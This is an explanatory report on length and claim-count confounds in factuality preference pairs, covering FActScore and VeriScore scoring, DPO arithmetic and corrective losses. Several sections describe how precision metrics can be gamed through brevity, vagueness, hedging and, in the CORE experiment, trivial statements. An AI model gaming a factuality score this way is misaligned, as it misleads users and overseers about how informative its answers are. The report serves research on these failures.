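# Length and claim-count confounds in factuality preference pairs ranked by verified claims

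## How are preference pairs ranked by checking claims?

Large language models write fluent text that mixes true statements with invented ones. Factuality tuning is further training intended to make the invented ones rarer. In one common form, software samples several answers to the same prompt, splits each answer into short checkable statements, looks up every statement in Wikipedia or on the web, and ranks the answers by the share of statements that the evidence supports. A training algorithm then makes the model more likely to write the higher-ranked answers and less likely to write the others. Much of the appeal is that no human has to judge the answers, because human fact-checking is slow and expensive. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) cite estimates that a professional fact-checker needs about nine minutes to check one model-written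 biography, and that annotating 505 of them costs about 2,000 dollars.

Ranking answers by their share of supported statements ignores how much information each answer contains. A short answer made of a few safe statements can therefore outrank a long, informative one, and a model trained on such rankings may learn to write less, even though the goal was to reduce its errors.

A *claim* is one checkable statement extracted from an answer; many papers call this an "atomic fact". If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports F of them, its *factual precision* is F/T and its *detail level* is F. A *verification-ranked pair* is two sampled answers to the same prompt, ordered by factual precision. The answer with the higher precision is the *chosen* response, and the other is the *rejected* response.

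Two answers to a request for a biography are ranked by precision, the share of their claims that are correct. Answer A makes 10 claims, 9 of them correct, for a precision of 0.90. Answer B makes the same 10 claims and 10 more, of which 6 are correct, so it has 15 correct out of 20 and a precision of 0.75. A becomes the chosen response, although B gives the reader six more true facts. B also makes five errors to A's one, so preferring A is defensible. But A would still be chosen if B had made 200 claims and got 150 of them right, because B's precision would still be 0.75.

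### From prompts to pairs

Tian and colleagues used two datasets. The first contains prompts for one-paragraph biographies of 463 well-known people, 288 of them reserved for training. The second contains six questions about each of 295 medical conditions, with 150 of the conditions reserved for training. Llama-1-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters, wrote ten answers to each biography prompt and six to each medical question. The answers were sampled at temperature 1.0, which means that each token is drawn with the probability the model assigns to it. Answers to the same prompt therefore differ in their claims as well as their wording.

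After scoring every answer, Tian and colleagues paired each answer with every other answer to the same prompt. They labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as chosen and dropped ties. With m prompts, n answers per prompt and k ties, this gives m·n(n−1)/2 − k pairs. The 288 training biographies, with ten answers and therefore 45 pairs each, yield up to 12,960 pairs, and the 900 medical questions, with 15 pairs each, yield up to 13,500.

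The rule requires no minimum gap between the two scores and sets no condition on length or the number of claims. It pairs every answer with every other, so the highest-scoring of ten answers is the preferred one in nine pairs. If that answer scored highest with four safe claims, the same four claims appear in training nine times as text to imitate.

Other pipelines keep the ranking but change how pairs are selected. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty et al., 2026), which tried to reproduce five tuning methods, describes one of them, FLAME, as ranking answers by factual precision when the prompt asks for facts and by a separate instruction-following reward when it does not. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov et al., 2026) sampled ten answers per prompt and kept only the pair with the widest gap in precision, provided that the gap exceeded 0.1 and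 the lengths were similar. That left 3,700 pairs from about 4,000 prompts.

### Extracting and verifying the claims

The usual scorers come from research on evaluation. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a scorer for biographies. It cuts an answer into sentences and has a language model break each sentence into facts that carry one piece of information each. For every fact, it retrieves five passages from the subject's own Wikipedia page, and a second model uses them to judge whether the fact is true or false. The score is the fraction of facts judged supported. Tian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to split the text into facts and a small Llama model, fine-tuned for fact-checking, to judge them.

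The facts being checked can be very small. In an example from Min and colleagues, one sentence about Ylona Garcia's television appearances yields eight facts, including that *ASAP* is a TV show. All eight count equally. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source reimplementation, lists equal weight as one of the method's three basic assumptions. The other two are that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues note that the score measures precision and not recall, so a model that generates fewer facts may score higher. They advise reporting the average number of facts alongside the score, but a pipeline that ranks pairs by precision alone leaves that number out.

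In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) object that FActScore treats everything in a text as checkable, including advice, opinion and metaphor. VeriScore's extractor reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that it can replace "he" with a name. It returns only claims that describe a single event or state, with the time and place details that identify it. Each claim then serves as a Google query, and a model compares the claim with up to ten search results. Song and colleagues' summary score adds a recall-type term, but Chen and colleagues ranked their pairs by the precision part.

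The choice of scorer changes T as well as F. If an answer contains three sentences of general encouragement, FActScore may extract several "facts" from them and count each as unsupported, while VeriScore should extract none. Song and colleagues found about two verifiable claims per sentence in model-written biographies and 0.03 in model-written fiction.

"Unsupported" is also a weaker verdict than "false". Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 extracted claims with their search results. The results supported 55 percent of the claims, contradicted only 2.8 percent, and were inconclusive for the rest, about two in five. VeriScore labels both the contradicted and the inconclusive claims unsupported, so some of B's five failures in the running example could be true statements that the search failed to confirm. Amatya and colleagues also found errors in VeriScore's rejections when they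 audited 300 claims. Where their two annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on about 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected.

F and T are noisy, and this noise can affect the ranking. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical claim lists for fewer than half of them. Checking biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web lowered precision by about twenty points for the methods that write long responses, and it changed the order of the methods. Amatya and colleagues were scoring finished models, most of them trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rather than building pairs. But a shift of that size is larger than the gap between A and B, and under the rule of Tian and colleagues, a one-point gap is enough to make a pair.

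### Scoring by the model's own confidence

Reference texts do not exist for every subject, so Tian and colleagues built a second scorer that doesn't need them. It relies on the model being well calibrated, which means, for example, that about 70 percent of the claims it assigns 70 percent confidence are correct. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, so that "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?". Llama-1-7b then answers the question 20 times, and the software groups the answers that match.

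Suppose 70 percent of the answers give 1955 as the cellist's year of birth and 30 percent give 1953. One variant of the scorer, maximum confidence, uses the share of the largest group, 0.70. The other, expected confidence, sums the squared shares, 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If the model is perfectly calibrated, this is the chance that a newly sampled answer is correct. An answer's score is the mean of its claims' scores.

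Under these formulas, a biography with the wrong year earns as much for that claim as one with the right year, because both claims are converted into the same question. The scorer favours answers limited to questions on which the model's confidence is high. The final score is again a mean, so it does not reflect the number of claims, just as when claims are checked against Wikipedia. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) describes a later method that also uses no outside evidence and selects pairs by consistency across sampled answers.

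### Training on the pairs

Tian and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on all the sampled answers, good and bad alike, and then trained it on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). The algorithm comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It adjusts the model so as to minimise this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

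Here x is the prompt, y_w is the chosen response (w for "win") and y_l is the rejected one (l for "lose"). π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters θ, assigns to the whole response y. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, so each fraction is the factor by which a response's probability has changed since this stage began. The positive number β sets how strongly the objective keeps the model close to the reference. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and 𝔼 is the average over all pairs in the dataset.

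The formula comes from an older two-stage method. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the preferences, assuming that the probability of one response beating another is σ of the difference between their rewards (the Bradley–Terry model). They then train the language model to earn a high reward without straying far from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, for the best solution to the second stage, the reward of a response equals β times the logarithm of its fraction, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's for the same prompt, so developers don't need a separate reward model.

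For the pair A and B, both fractions are 1 when training starts, so their logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If later steps raise the logarithm for A to 2 and lower the one for B to −3, with β at 0.1, the bracket inside σ becomes 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47. Each update raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, with the strongest push on pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order.

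The two precision scores only determine which answer is y_w. They don't enter this calculation, so scores of 0.90 and 0.75 produce the same training example as scores of 0.90 and 0.10. DPO also trains on a fixed set of pairs, so no checker inspects what the model writes as it changes. The model can learn any consistent difference between chosen and rejected texts, whether in the facts, the length, the number of claims or the amount of hedging.

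### Length, claim count and detail level

A *length confound* is a systematic difference in length between chosen and rejected responses that a model can learn in training instead of accuracy. A *claim-count confound* is the same kind of difference in the number of claims, T, and it can exist even when lengths match. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in summaries of hospital stays, where a model can look more factual by writing shorter, vaguer summaries that offer less to check.

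Length is a poor stand-in for detail level. Chen and colleagues point out that a model can lengthen a response with false claims, which add words and raise T but leave F where it was. Two variants of the running example help to keep the quantities apart (the word counts are invented):

| Response | Words | Claims (T) | Detail level (F) | Precision (F/T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
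| B | 240 | 20 | 15 | 0.75 |
| A, padded with opinion and transitions | 240 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| B, with three errors corrected | 240 | 20 | 18 | 0.90 |

If most pairs in a dataset resemble A against B, both confounds are present. Pairs like padded A against B would pass any check on length, but the chosen response still makes half as many claims as B, so its claim density (claims per unit of text) is also half. The padding leaves T at 10 only if the extractor ignores opinion, as VeriScore's should. Factuality tuning needs pairs like corrected B against B, because the two responses match in words and in claims and differ only in how many of the claims are right.

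Even if a chosen response matches the rejected one in length and T and does better on F, it can still give the reader less information, because a vague claim can count as much as a specific one. For example, "born in the 1950s" and "born in 1955" can each count as one claim, but the first is much harder to get wrong.

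## Why does the higher-scoring response tend to say less?

When a pipeline ranks answers by factual precision, four things favour the answer that says less. Claims a model makes later in an answer are somewhat less reliable than the ones it starts with. A score based on few claims varies widely, so short answers often get the highest scores. Vague claims are harder to get wrong than specific ones. Leaving out a fact doesn't lower the score. Experiments support the points about later claims and vagueness, and the other two follow from arithmetic. The combined size of these effects in real preference data is much less clear.

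### Added claims are less reliable

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and varied only the requested length, from about 100 words to about 500. They checked each claim against a Wikipedia page and, if the page did not support it, against Google results. Precision fell from about 94.5 percent at 100 words to 92.2 percent at 200 and 90.5 percent near 500. In a second task, describing 140 subjects other than people, precision fell from 98.1 to 96.9 percent over the same range.

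These slopes are small. Accuracy falls by about one percentage point per extra hundred words in the biographies, and by about a third of that in the second task. More than half of the biography decline comes between 100 and 200 words. If claims are spread evenly over the text, an average of 90.5 percent means the words beyond the first hundred are about 89.5 percent accurate. About one in ten added claims is then wrong, compared with one in eighteen in the 100-word version.

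Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations on the biographies. One was that early errors cause later ones. They marked every claim in a response as right or wrong and measured how each mark correlated with later marks. The correlation was about 0.1 for the next claim and close to zero for claims after that. They also falsified the first sentence of each biography, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let the model continue. The text after the first sentence was 91.2 percent accurate, compared with 90.8 percent with the original opening, so the planted errors did not lead to more errors.

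A long preceding text might also make accuracy harder to maintain. In a test of this, the model wrote a section of varying length on the subject's early life or personal life, then a 200-word section on the subject's career. Only the career section was scored, and its precision stayed between 92.2 and 92.8 percent however long the first section was.

The explanation that held up is facts exhaustion, Zhao and colleagues' term for a model using its reliable knowledge first and then falling back on less reliable details. They compared 400 words on a single topic with 400 words split between two topics, and balanced the prompts so that both conditions covered the same topics. Splitting raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points. For early life and career together, precision rose from 86.0 to 88.3 percent. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, because nobody can inspect GPT-4o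 to see which facts it has left.

Their figures by sentence fit the same explanation. First sentences were 97.1 percent accurate and second sentences 92.0 percent. Much of the drop in accuracy happens by the second sentence, probably because a biography opens with the person's name, nationality and occupation, which are hard to get wrong.

It's less certain that the slope carries over to preference pairs. Zhao and colleagues set the length by instruction and used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token. Tian and colleagues generated their pairs by random sampling from a much weaker model, without changing the instruction. A weaker model may run out of reliable facts sooner, which would make the slope steeper, but the length experiment covered only GPT-4o. The earlier findings that Zhao and colleagues cite are also mixed. Several papers found more errors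 later in a text, but one, on models that describe images, found no such increase in longer descriptions.

FActScore can itself lower the scores of longer responses, because it checks claims only against the subject's Wikipedia page. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty includes the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's page does not mention this, so FActScore counts it as an error. Longer biographies probably contain more of these side details. FActScore's verdicts matched the majority verdict of human annotators on 70 percent of 786 claims, compared with 89 percent for the two-step checker of Zhao and colleagues. A pipeline that ranks pairs with FActScore could therefore penalise length more heavily than Zhao and colleagues' curves suggest, even where the added claims are true.

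### A few claims make a noisy score

Suppose instead that length has no effect on reliability, and each claim is correct with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The following numbers are this report's own calculations from the binomial distribution, not results from any paper.

If each claim is independently correct with probability 0.8, an answer with 5 claims is perfect 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵), and an answer with 20 claims 1 percent of the time (0.8²⁰). But short answers are also more likely to score 0.6 or less (26 percent do, compared with 3 percent of long ones), so the bias toward them is mild. When one answer of each length is compared, the short one scores higher in about 48 percent of cases, the long one in 42 percent, and they tie in 10 percent. Excluding ties, the short answer wins 53 percent of the time.

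The selection rule can strengthen this tendency. Chen and colleagues looked for the pair with the widest gap in precision among ten samples, which without further conditions means pairing the best answer with the worst. If five of the samples have 5 claims each and five have 20, at least one short answer is perfect 86 percent of the time, but at least one long answer is perfect only 6 percent of the time. As a result, a short answer takes first place outright in 81 percent of such sets and last place outright in 71 percent.

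Both members of the pair are short in 56 percent of sets. The chosen answer is short and the rejected one long in 20 percent, and the reverse is true in 11 percent. Both are long in only 1 percent. In the remaining eighth, a short and a long answer tie for first or last place, which leaves the pair undecided. When the sizes differ, the short answer is chosen 65 percent of the time. Across all decided pairs, chosen responses average 7.1 claims and rejected ones 8.6, compared with 12.5 across all ten samples. This rule therefore fills both sides of the training set with unusually short answers, and the chosen ones are shorter on average.

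Noise also combines with the drop in accuracy as answers get longer. Suppose 76 percent of the claims in the long answer are correct, compared with 80 percent in the short one, the same four-point drop that Zhao and colleagues measured in biographies. The short answer then wins 61 percent of decided comparisons, even when pairs aren't selected for extreme scores.

| Comparison of a 5-claim with a 20-claim answer | Short one chosen | Long one chosen | Short one's share when sizes differ |
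|---|---|---|---|
| One of each, all claims 80% reliable | 48% | 42% | 53% |
| One of each, long answer's claims 76% reliable | 56% | 35% | 61% |
| Best against worst of ten, all claims 80% reliable | 20% | 11% | 65% |

Discarding pairs with nearly equal scores changes little. *FLAME* (2024), a paper on factuality tuning, describes discarding pairs whose factuality scores differ by less than 0.2. When each pair has one short and one long answer of equal reliability, the short answer scores higher in 52 percent of the pairs that remain under that rule.

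The setup exaggerates the effect of chance in one respect, since ten answers to the same prompt will rarely differ fourfold in their number of claims. Chance also matters less when answers contain many claims. The GPT-4o biographies in the falsified-opening test contained about 60 claims after the first sentence, enough to make the ratio fairly stable. But errors cluster slightly, which makes scores a little noisier than the binomial distribution implies. The correlation between neighbouring claims was 0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Noise in the scores should matter most for pipelines that train on one-paragraph answers.

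### Vague claims are harder to get wrong

An answer can also score higher by making less precise claims, even if it is no shorter and makes just as many. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, treat a claim as the set of possible situations in which it would be true, so a less precise claim covers a larger set. Asked when Brexit happened, a model might most often answer 2020 but sometimes 2019 or 2016. "In 2019 or 2020" is true in every situation where "in 2020" is true, and in some others, so it can't be less probable. If a speaker keeps widening the claim, it eventually covers every possible situation, which amounts to declining to answer.

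Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, put numbers on what the reader loses. They measure a claim by how far it narrows down the candidates:

$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log |\mathcal{E}_c|}{\log |\mathcal{E}|}$$

Here 𝓔 is the set of all entities of the relevant kind and 𝓔_c is the subset that fits the claim. The database Wikidata lists about 12.35 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. "X is a person" fits everyone, so it scores zero, but factual precision gives all three claims the same weight.

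Goren and colleagues also tested how much accuracy a model can gain this way. Five models, among them GPT-5.2 and the open Qwen3-4B, rated their confidence in each claim of their own answers. Software then either deleted the low-confidence claims or replaced them with more general versions. Averaged over all levels of retained information, the error rate was about 21 percent lower with generalising than with deleting on biographies, and 13 percent lower on questions from 38 subject areas. So for the same loss of information, generalising claims improves accuracy more than deleting them. The change would not be visible in a word count or in T.

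The largest effects come from a deliberate attempt to game the score. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, wrote a few biographies full of obvious statements, had the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct generate more in the same style, and fine-tuned Mistral on the results. Its precision rose from 54.0 to 83.0 percent under FActScore, and from 61.7 to 84.8 percent under SAFE, which checks claims with Google Search. After the same training, GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2 percent under FActScore, well above Mistral's original 54.0 percent.

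Gains were smaller where normal answers already scored well. Precision rose from 79.9 to 86.7 percent on geography questions and only from 83.4 to 83.6 percent on medical questions. The experiment shows how much triviality can raise the score, but not how often it does so in ordinary sampled answers. Ten samples from one model at one temperature probably differ far less in vagueness than Mistral's answers from before and after this training.

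A long answer can also contain little information. A second version of Mistral, trained to repeat and paraphrase the safest facts, scored 78.0 percent under FActScore. Repetition adds words and claims, so when it determines the ranking, the chosen response may be the longer one.

This depends on the checker accepting the vaguer claim. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme complain that many automatic metrics reject answers that are more or less specific than the reference, and they adjusted their own evaluation prompt to avoid this. The results for Mistral and GPT-2 suggest that FActScore and SAFE readily accept obvious statements. A checker that looks for matching wording could still reject "born in the 1950s" when its source gives only an exact date.

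### Hedged sentences may drop out of the count

The effect of a hedged sentence such as "he reportedly studied in Vienna" depends on how the extractor handles it before the checking step. If the extractor skips the sentence, F and T don't change. If it removes the hedge and passes on "he studied in Vienna", the claim counts like any confident one. If it keeps the hedge, the checker has to decide whether a source supports the claim that this was reported.

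These choices can change a ranking. If the extractor skipped hedged sentences, hedging the ten extra claims in answer B from the earlier example could raise its score from 0.75 to 0.90, level with A, without changing any facts.

Published descriptions of extractors don't settle whether hedging is rewarded. Song and colleagues' extractor skips opinions, so it might skip a doubtful fact that a cautious model phrases as an opinion. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) presents Claimify, an extractor with a separate selection step in which a language model discards sentences that contain nothing verifiable and rewrites mixed sentences to keep only the verifiable parts. That rewrite could plausibly remove a word like "reportedly", which would leave an unhedged claim and no reward for the hedge. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme say it is unclear how evaluation should treat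 uncertain assertions.

Existing measurements of extractors concern other kinds of error. *Peerify* (2026) compares extractors on the text of scientific peer reviews using F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of extracted claims that are right with the share of true claims found. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 0.707, while the stronger o4-mini and GPT-5-mini scored 0.895 and 0.915. Most of the gap came from claims that the small model missed. If an extractor misses claims at random, every answer's T shrinks and its score gets noisier. If it mostly misses complicated or qualified claims, it favours answers that qualify a lot.

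*Peerify* does not break the missed claims down in this way. *DecMetrics* (2025) notes that an extractor can also alter a claim as it copies it. In one example, the model gets an actor's date of birth wrong and the extractor writes down the correct one, so the error passes as a supported fact. None of these papers reports how often an extractor skips a hedged sentence, strips the hedge or keeps it. The idea that hedging raises precision by removing sentences from the count is plausible but untested.

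### Leaving a fact out costs nothing

Factual precision does not penalize an answer for leaving out relevant facts. Chen and colleagues give an extreme example in which an answer with one correct fact and an answer with 50 correct facts both score 1.0, although the first is far easier to write. They also explain why most scorers lack a reliable measure of recall, the share of the relevant facts that an answer includes. Measuring recall requires a list of every relevant fact for each question, and no such list exists for open-ended questions.

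Suppose an answer has F supported claims out of T, for a score of F/T, and we cut one claim that has probability q of being supported. The expected score becomes (F − q)/(T − 1), which is higher than F/T exactly when q is less than F/T. So a claim helps the score only if it is more likely to be supported than the answer's average claim. In an answer with precision 0.90, a fact that is 85 percent likely to be true lowers the expected score, even though most readers would probably want it. Cutting that fact raises the average, which makes the next-weakest fact a candidate for removal, and repeating the process eventually leaves only the safest claim.

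The model writes all ten answers before any are scored, so none of them goes through this process, but the same inequality ranks them. If two answers share the same safe claims and one adds less certain ones, the one that stops early has the higher expected precision. Even a slight decline in reliability therefore matters, because the score gives no offsetting credit for true facts.

The trade-off between accuracy and the amount of information also appears when a model is asked for a specific level of accuracy. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to meet such requests, using training examples made by removing as little low-confidence content as possible to reach each level. Asked for full accuracy, the model produced answers containing only verified facts 23.6 percent of the time, which the untuned baselines never managed. It also kept more facts than a baseline at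 a similar level of accuracy. Even though its training was designed to preserve information, the model became more accurate by leaving out the least certain details.

### Are chosen responses shorter in practice?

The most direct evidence would be the average length and number of claims for the chosen and rejected responses in a real set of verification-ranked pairs. No one appears to have published these figures. Chen and colleagues say that more factual responses tend to be shorter because they lack the non-factual statements, so chosen responses are more likely to be the short ones. They therefore discarded every pair in which the chosen response's length differed from the rejected one's by more than 10 percent, but they give no lengths or claim counts for the pairs before that filter. *FLAME* reports the length of the models' answers after training, not the length of the responses in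 the preference pairs. The lack of published claim counts is odd because any pipeline that ranks by F/T has already counted the claims in every response.

The closest available evidence comes from a different kind of preference pair. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained models to recall facts from a set of documents, using a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer to the same question as the rejected one. The two answers differed greatly in length, and in format and phrasing. About two thirds of the rejected answers agreed with the reference on the facts, so most pairs differed in style and not in accuracy.

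Much of the difference in length probably arises because a reference answer and a model's answer have different authors. In a verification-ranked pair, the same model writes both responses, so the gap should be much smaller. The slopes in GPT-4o's biographies and the arithmetic of small counts suggest that a moderate tilt toward the shorter response is more likely than an overwhelming one.

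## How does preference training learn brevity from such pairs, and can the loss be corrected?

Even a moderate tilt toward shorter chosen responses gives DPO something to learn, because its loss compares whole responses, including the point at which each one stops. A language model writes one token at a time and ends its answer with a special stop token. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of all these tokens. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the quantity that DPO raises for the chosen response and lowers for the rejected one has one term per token. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, group these terms by sentence:

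$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{i}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}$$

Here s_i is the i-th sentence and s_{<i} is the text before it. The stop token adds one more term at the end.

Suppose two answers both begin "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She won two Nobel Prizes." The first answer ends there. The second goes on: "Her daughter Irène also won one. Curie died in Geneva." Curie died in France, so if each sentence counts as one claim, the short answer has a precision of 1.0 and the long one 0.75. The short answer becomes the chosen response. The two shared sentences add the same amount to both sums and cancel. With ρ for the log-ratio of a piece of text, what remains inside the loss is β times

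$$\rho(\text{stop}\mid s_1s_2)-\rho(s_3\mid s_1s_2)-\rho(s_4\mid s_1s_2s_3)-\rho(\text{stop}\mid s_1s_2s_3s_4)$$

Training increases this quantity. The model becomes more likely to stop after the second sentence and less likely to write the false sentence about Geneva, but also less likely to write the true one about Irène. The last term makes stopping after the fourth sentence less likely, though a model that tends to stop after the second rarely gets that far.

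For example, suppose the untuned model stops after the second sentence 20 percent of the time, continues with "Her" 30 percent of the time, and picks another token the rest of the time. The model computes these probabilities from a raw score for each token. For this pair, DPO raises the score of the stop token, lowers the score of "Her" by the same amount, and leaves the other scores alone. Once both scores have moved by 1, the model stops 47 percent of the time and writes "Her" 10 percent of the time. These results are calculated from the loss using invented starting values, not measured. The calculation also assumes that each score can be adjusted separately, which isn't true in a real network.

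A tendency to stop early also carries over to other prompts. Learning where Curie died doesn't help with anyone else's biography, but learning to stop sooner lowers the loss on every pair whose chosen response is shorter. Length also affects the loss because DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens. If every token's log-probability falls by 0.01, the sum falls by 1.6 for a chosen response of 160 tokens and by 3.2 for a rejected one of 320. The chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, which lowers the DPO loss even though the model has learned nothing about which claims are true.

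However, the shorter output after factuality tuning sometimes comes from supervised fine-tuning rather than DPO. Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with FLAME's two stages, supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. Before this training, the model made about 28 claims per biography. The supervised stage cut that to about 23, and DPO left it at 23.5. They suggest that the supervised stage had already set the length and format of the answers. They trained small added sets of weights (LoRA adapters) instead of the whole network, which may also have limited what DPO could change.

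### A small gap in the data can become a large one in the output

Earlier work on length in DPO studied answers that grew too long. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two sets of human preferences. Chosen answers were on average 5 percent longer than rejected ones in Anthropic's dialogue data and 8 percent longer in a set of Reddit summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

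Much of the change came early. On the dialogue data, answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data). The model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked in the same period, but length kept growing. Park and colleagues suggest that DPO quickly learns to produce longer answers and then fails to learn subtler features of a good answer.

They also compared the implicit reward, β times the log-ratio, with answer length. The two had little or no correlation on the answers in the preference data, but length explained 30 to 46 percent of the reward's variance on answers the tuned model wrote itself. A check on the training pairs alone could therefore miss a length bias that appears when the model writes its own answers.

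Training on factuality pairs might amplify a small length gap in the same way, but towards shorter answers. This experiment doesn't establish that, because answers have more room to grow than to shrink, and the five percent gap in human preferences may accompany other differences that favour long text. It does show that the average length gap in a dataset can be a poor predictor of how much the model's answers change in length.

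### The length penalty has to change sign

Park and colleagues' remedy subtracts α|y| from the reward, where |y| is the number of tokens in the response and α is a constant. They then repeat the derivation of DPO with this new objective. The result differs from the standard loss by one term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|\right)\right]$$

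The extra term changes each pair's weight in the gradient. This weight is 1 − σ(z), where z is everything inside the inner brackets. At the start of training, standard DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. A positive α lowers the weight of pairs whose chosen answer is longer and raises the weight of pairs whose chosen answer is shorter.

For factuality pairs, a positive α strengthens the bias toward brevity instead of correcting it. If the chosen response has 160 tokens, the rejected one has 320, and α is 0.01, the extra term is −1.6. The pair's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.83, so the model learns brevity faster. If α is −0.01, the extra term is +1.6 and the weight falls to 0.17, while a pair with the lengths reversed gets a weight of 0.83.

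The right value of α follows from the same algebra. Suppose ranking by precision acts like a reward of q − b|y|, where q is the quality the developer wants and b is an unintended penalty per token. Setting α to −b cancels the penalty and leaves q. A value closer to zero leaves some of the bias in place, and a more negative one rewards length. Developers would have to estimate b from their own pairs, and a constant penalty per token is only an approximation.

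A negative α also rewards every token equally, whether it belongs to a true claim, a false one or padding. For two responses of the same length, the correction is zero even if one makes half as many claims, so it can't address a claim-count confound. Park and colleagues note that their derivation works for other regularisers, so a developer could replace the number of tokens with the number of supported claims. They tested only length, and caution that the method needs an explicit penalty and may not prevent exploitation along other dimensions.

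The penalty worked well on the problem it was designed for. At matched average lengths, the regularised models had win rates close to 20 percent higher on dialogue and 15 percent higher on summaries than DPO models held short by a large β. But the experiments used human preferences and one small model, so they don't show how a negative α would behave on verification-ranked pairs.

### Normalising and sampling leave the stop token in place

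Other losses are designed to stop longer responses from counting for more just because they have more tokens. SimPO removes this imbalance by dividing each response's log-probability by its number of tokens, and it also drops the reference model. SamPO removes it by using all the tokens of the shorter response and a random sample of the same number from the longer one.

With either change, the loss in the Curie example still trains the model to stop after the second sentence and discourages it from mentioning Irène. If the rejected answer has twice as many tokens as the chosen one, dividing by length gives each token in the chosen answer, including the stop token, twice the weight of a token in the rejected answer. Sampling always keeps the shorter answer's stop token and keeps "Her" in the longer answer half the time.

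*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a third approach, LD-DPO, which rewrites the likelihood to separate a preference for verbosity from the other preferences in the data. The paper reports better performance with outputs 10 to 40 percent shorter. Shorter outputs are an improvement when the training data favours long answers, but factuality pairs need a correction that restores length. None of these losses uses the checker's verdicts on individual claims, so none can treat the sentence about Irène differently from the one about Geneva.

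### Mask-DPO stops penalising true sentences

Gu and colleagues used those verdicts directly to build preference pairs. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 32 answers to each of 8,046 questions, and a separate model, ANAH-v2, labelled every sentence as correct or hallucinated. The answer with the highest share of correct sentences became the chosen response, and the one with the lowest share became the rejected one.

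Training then ignores the hallucinated sentences of the chosen response and the correct sentences of the rejected one. With a_i = 0 for a correct sentence and a_i = 1 for a hallucinated one, the masked sums and the loss are

$$M_w=\sum_{i\in y_w}\mathbb{1}[a_i=0]\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})},\qquad M_l=\sum_{j\in y_l}\mathbb{1}[a_j=1]\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})}$$

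$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Mask\text{-}DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta M_w-\beta M_l\right)\right]$$

The symbol 𝟙[·] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In the Curie pair, the mask drops the first three sentences of the rejected answer. The model learns to write the two opening sentences and to avoid the sentence about Geneva, and the loss no longer penalizes the sentence about Irène.

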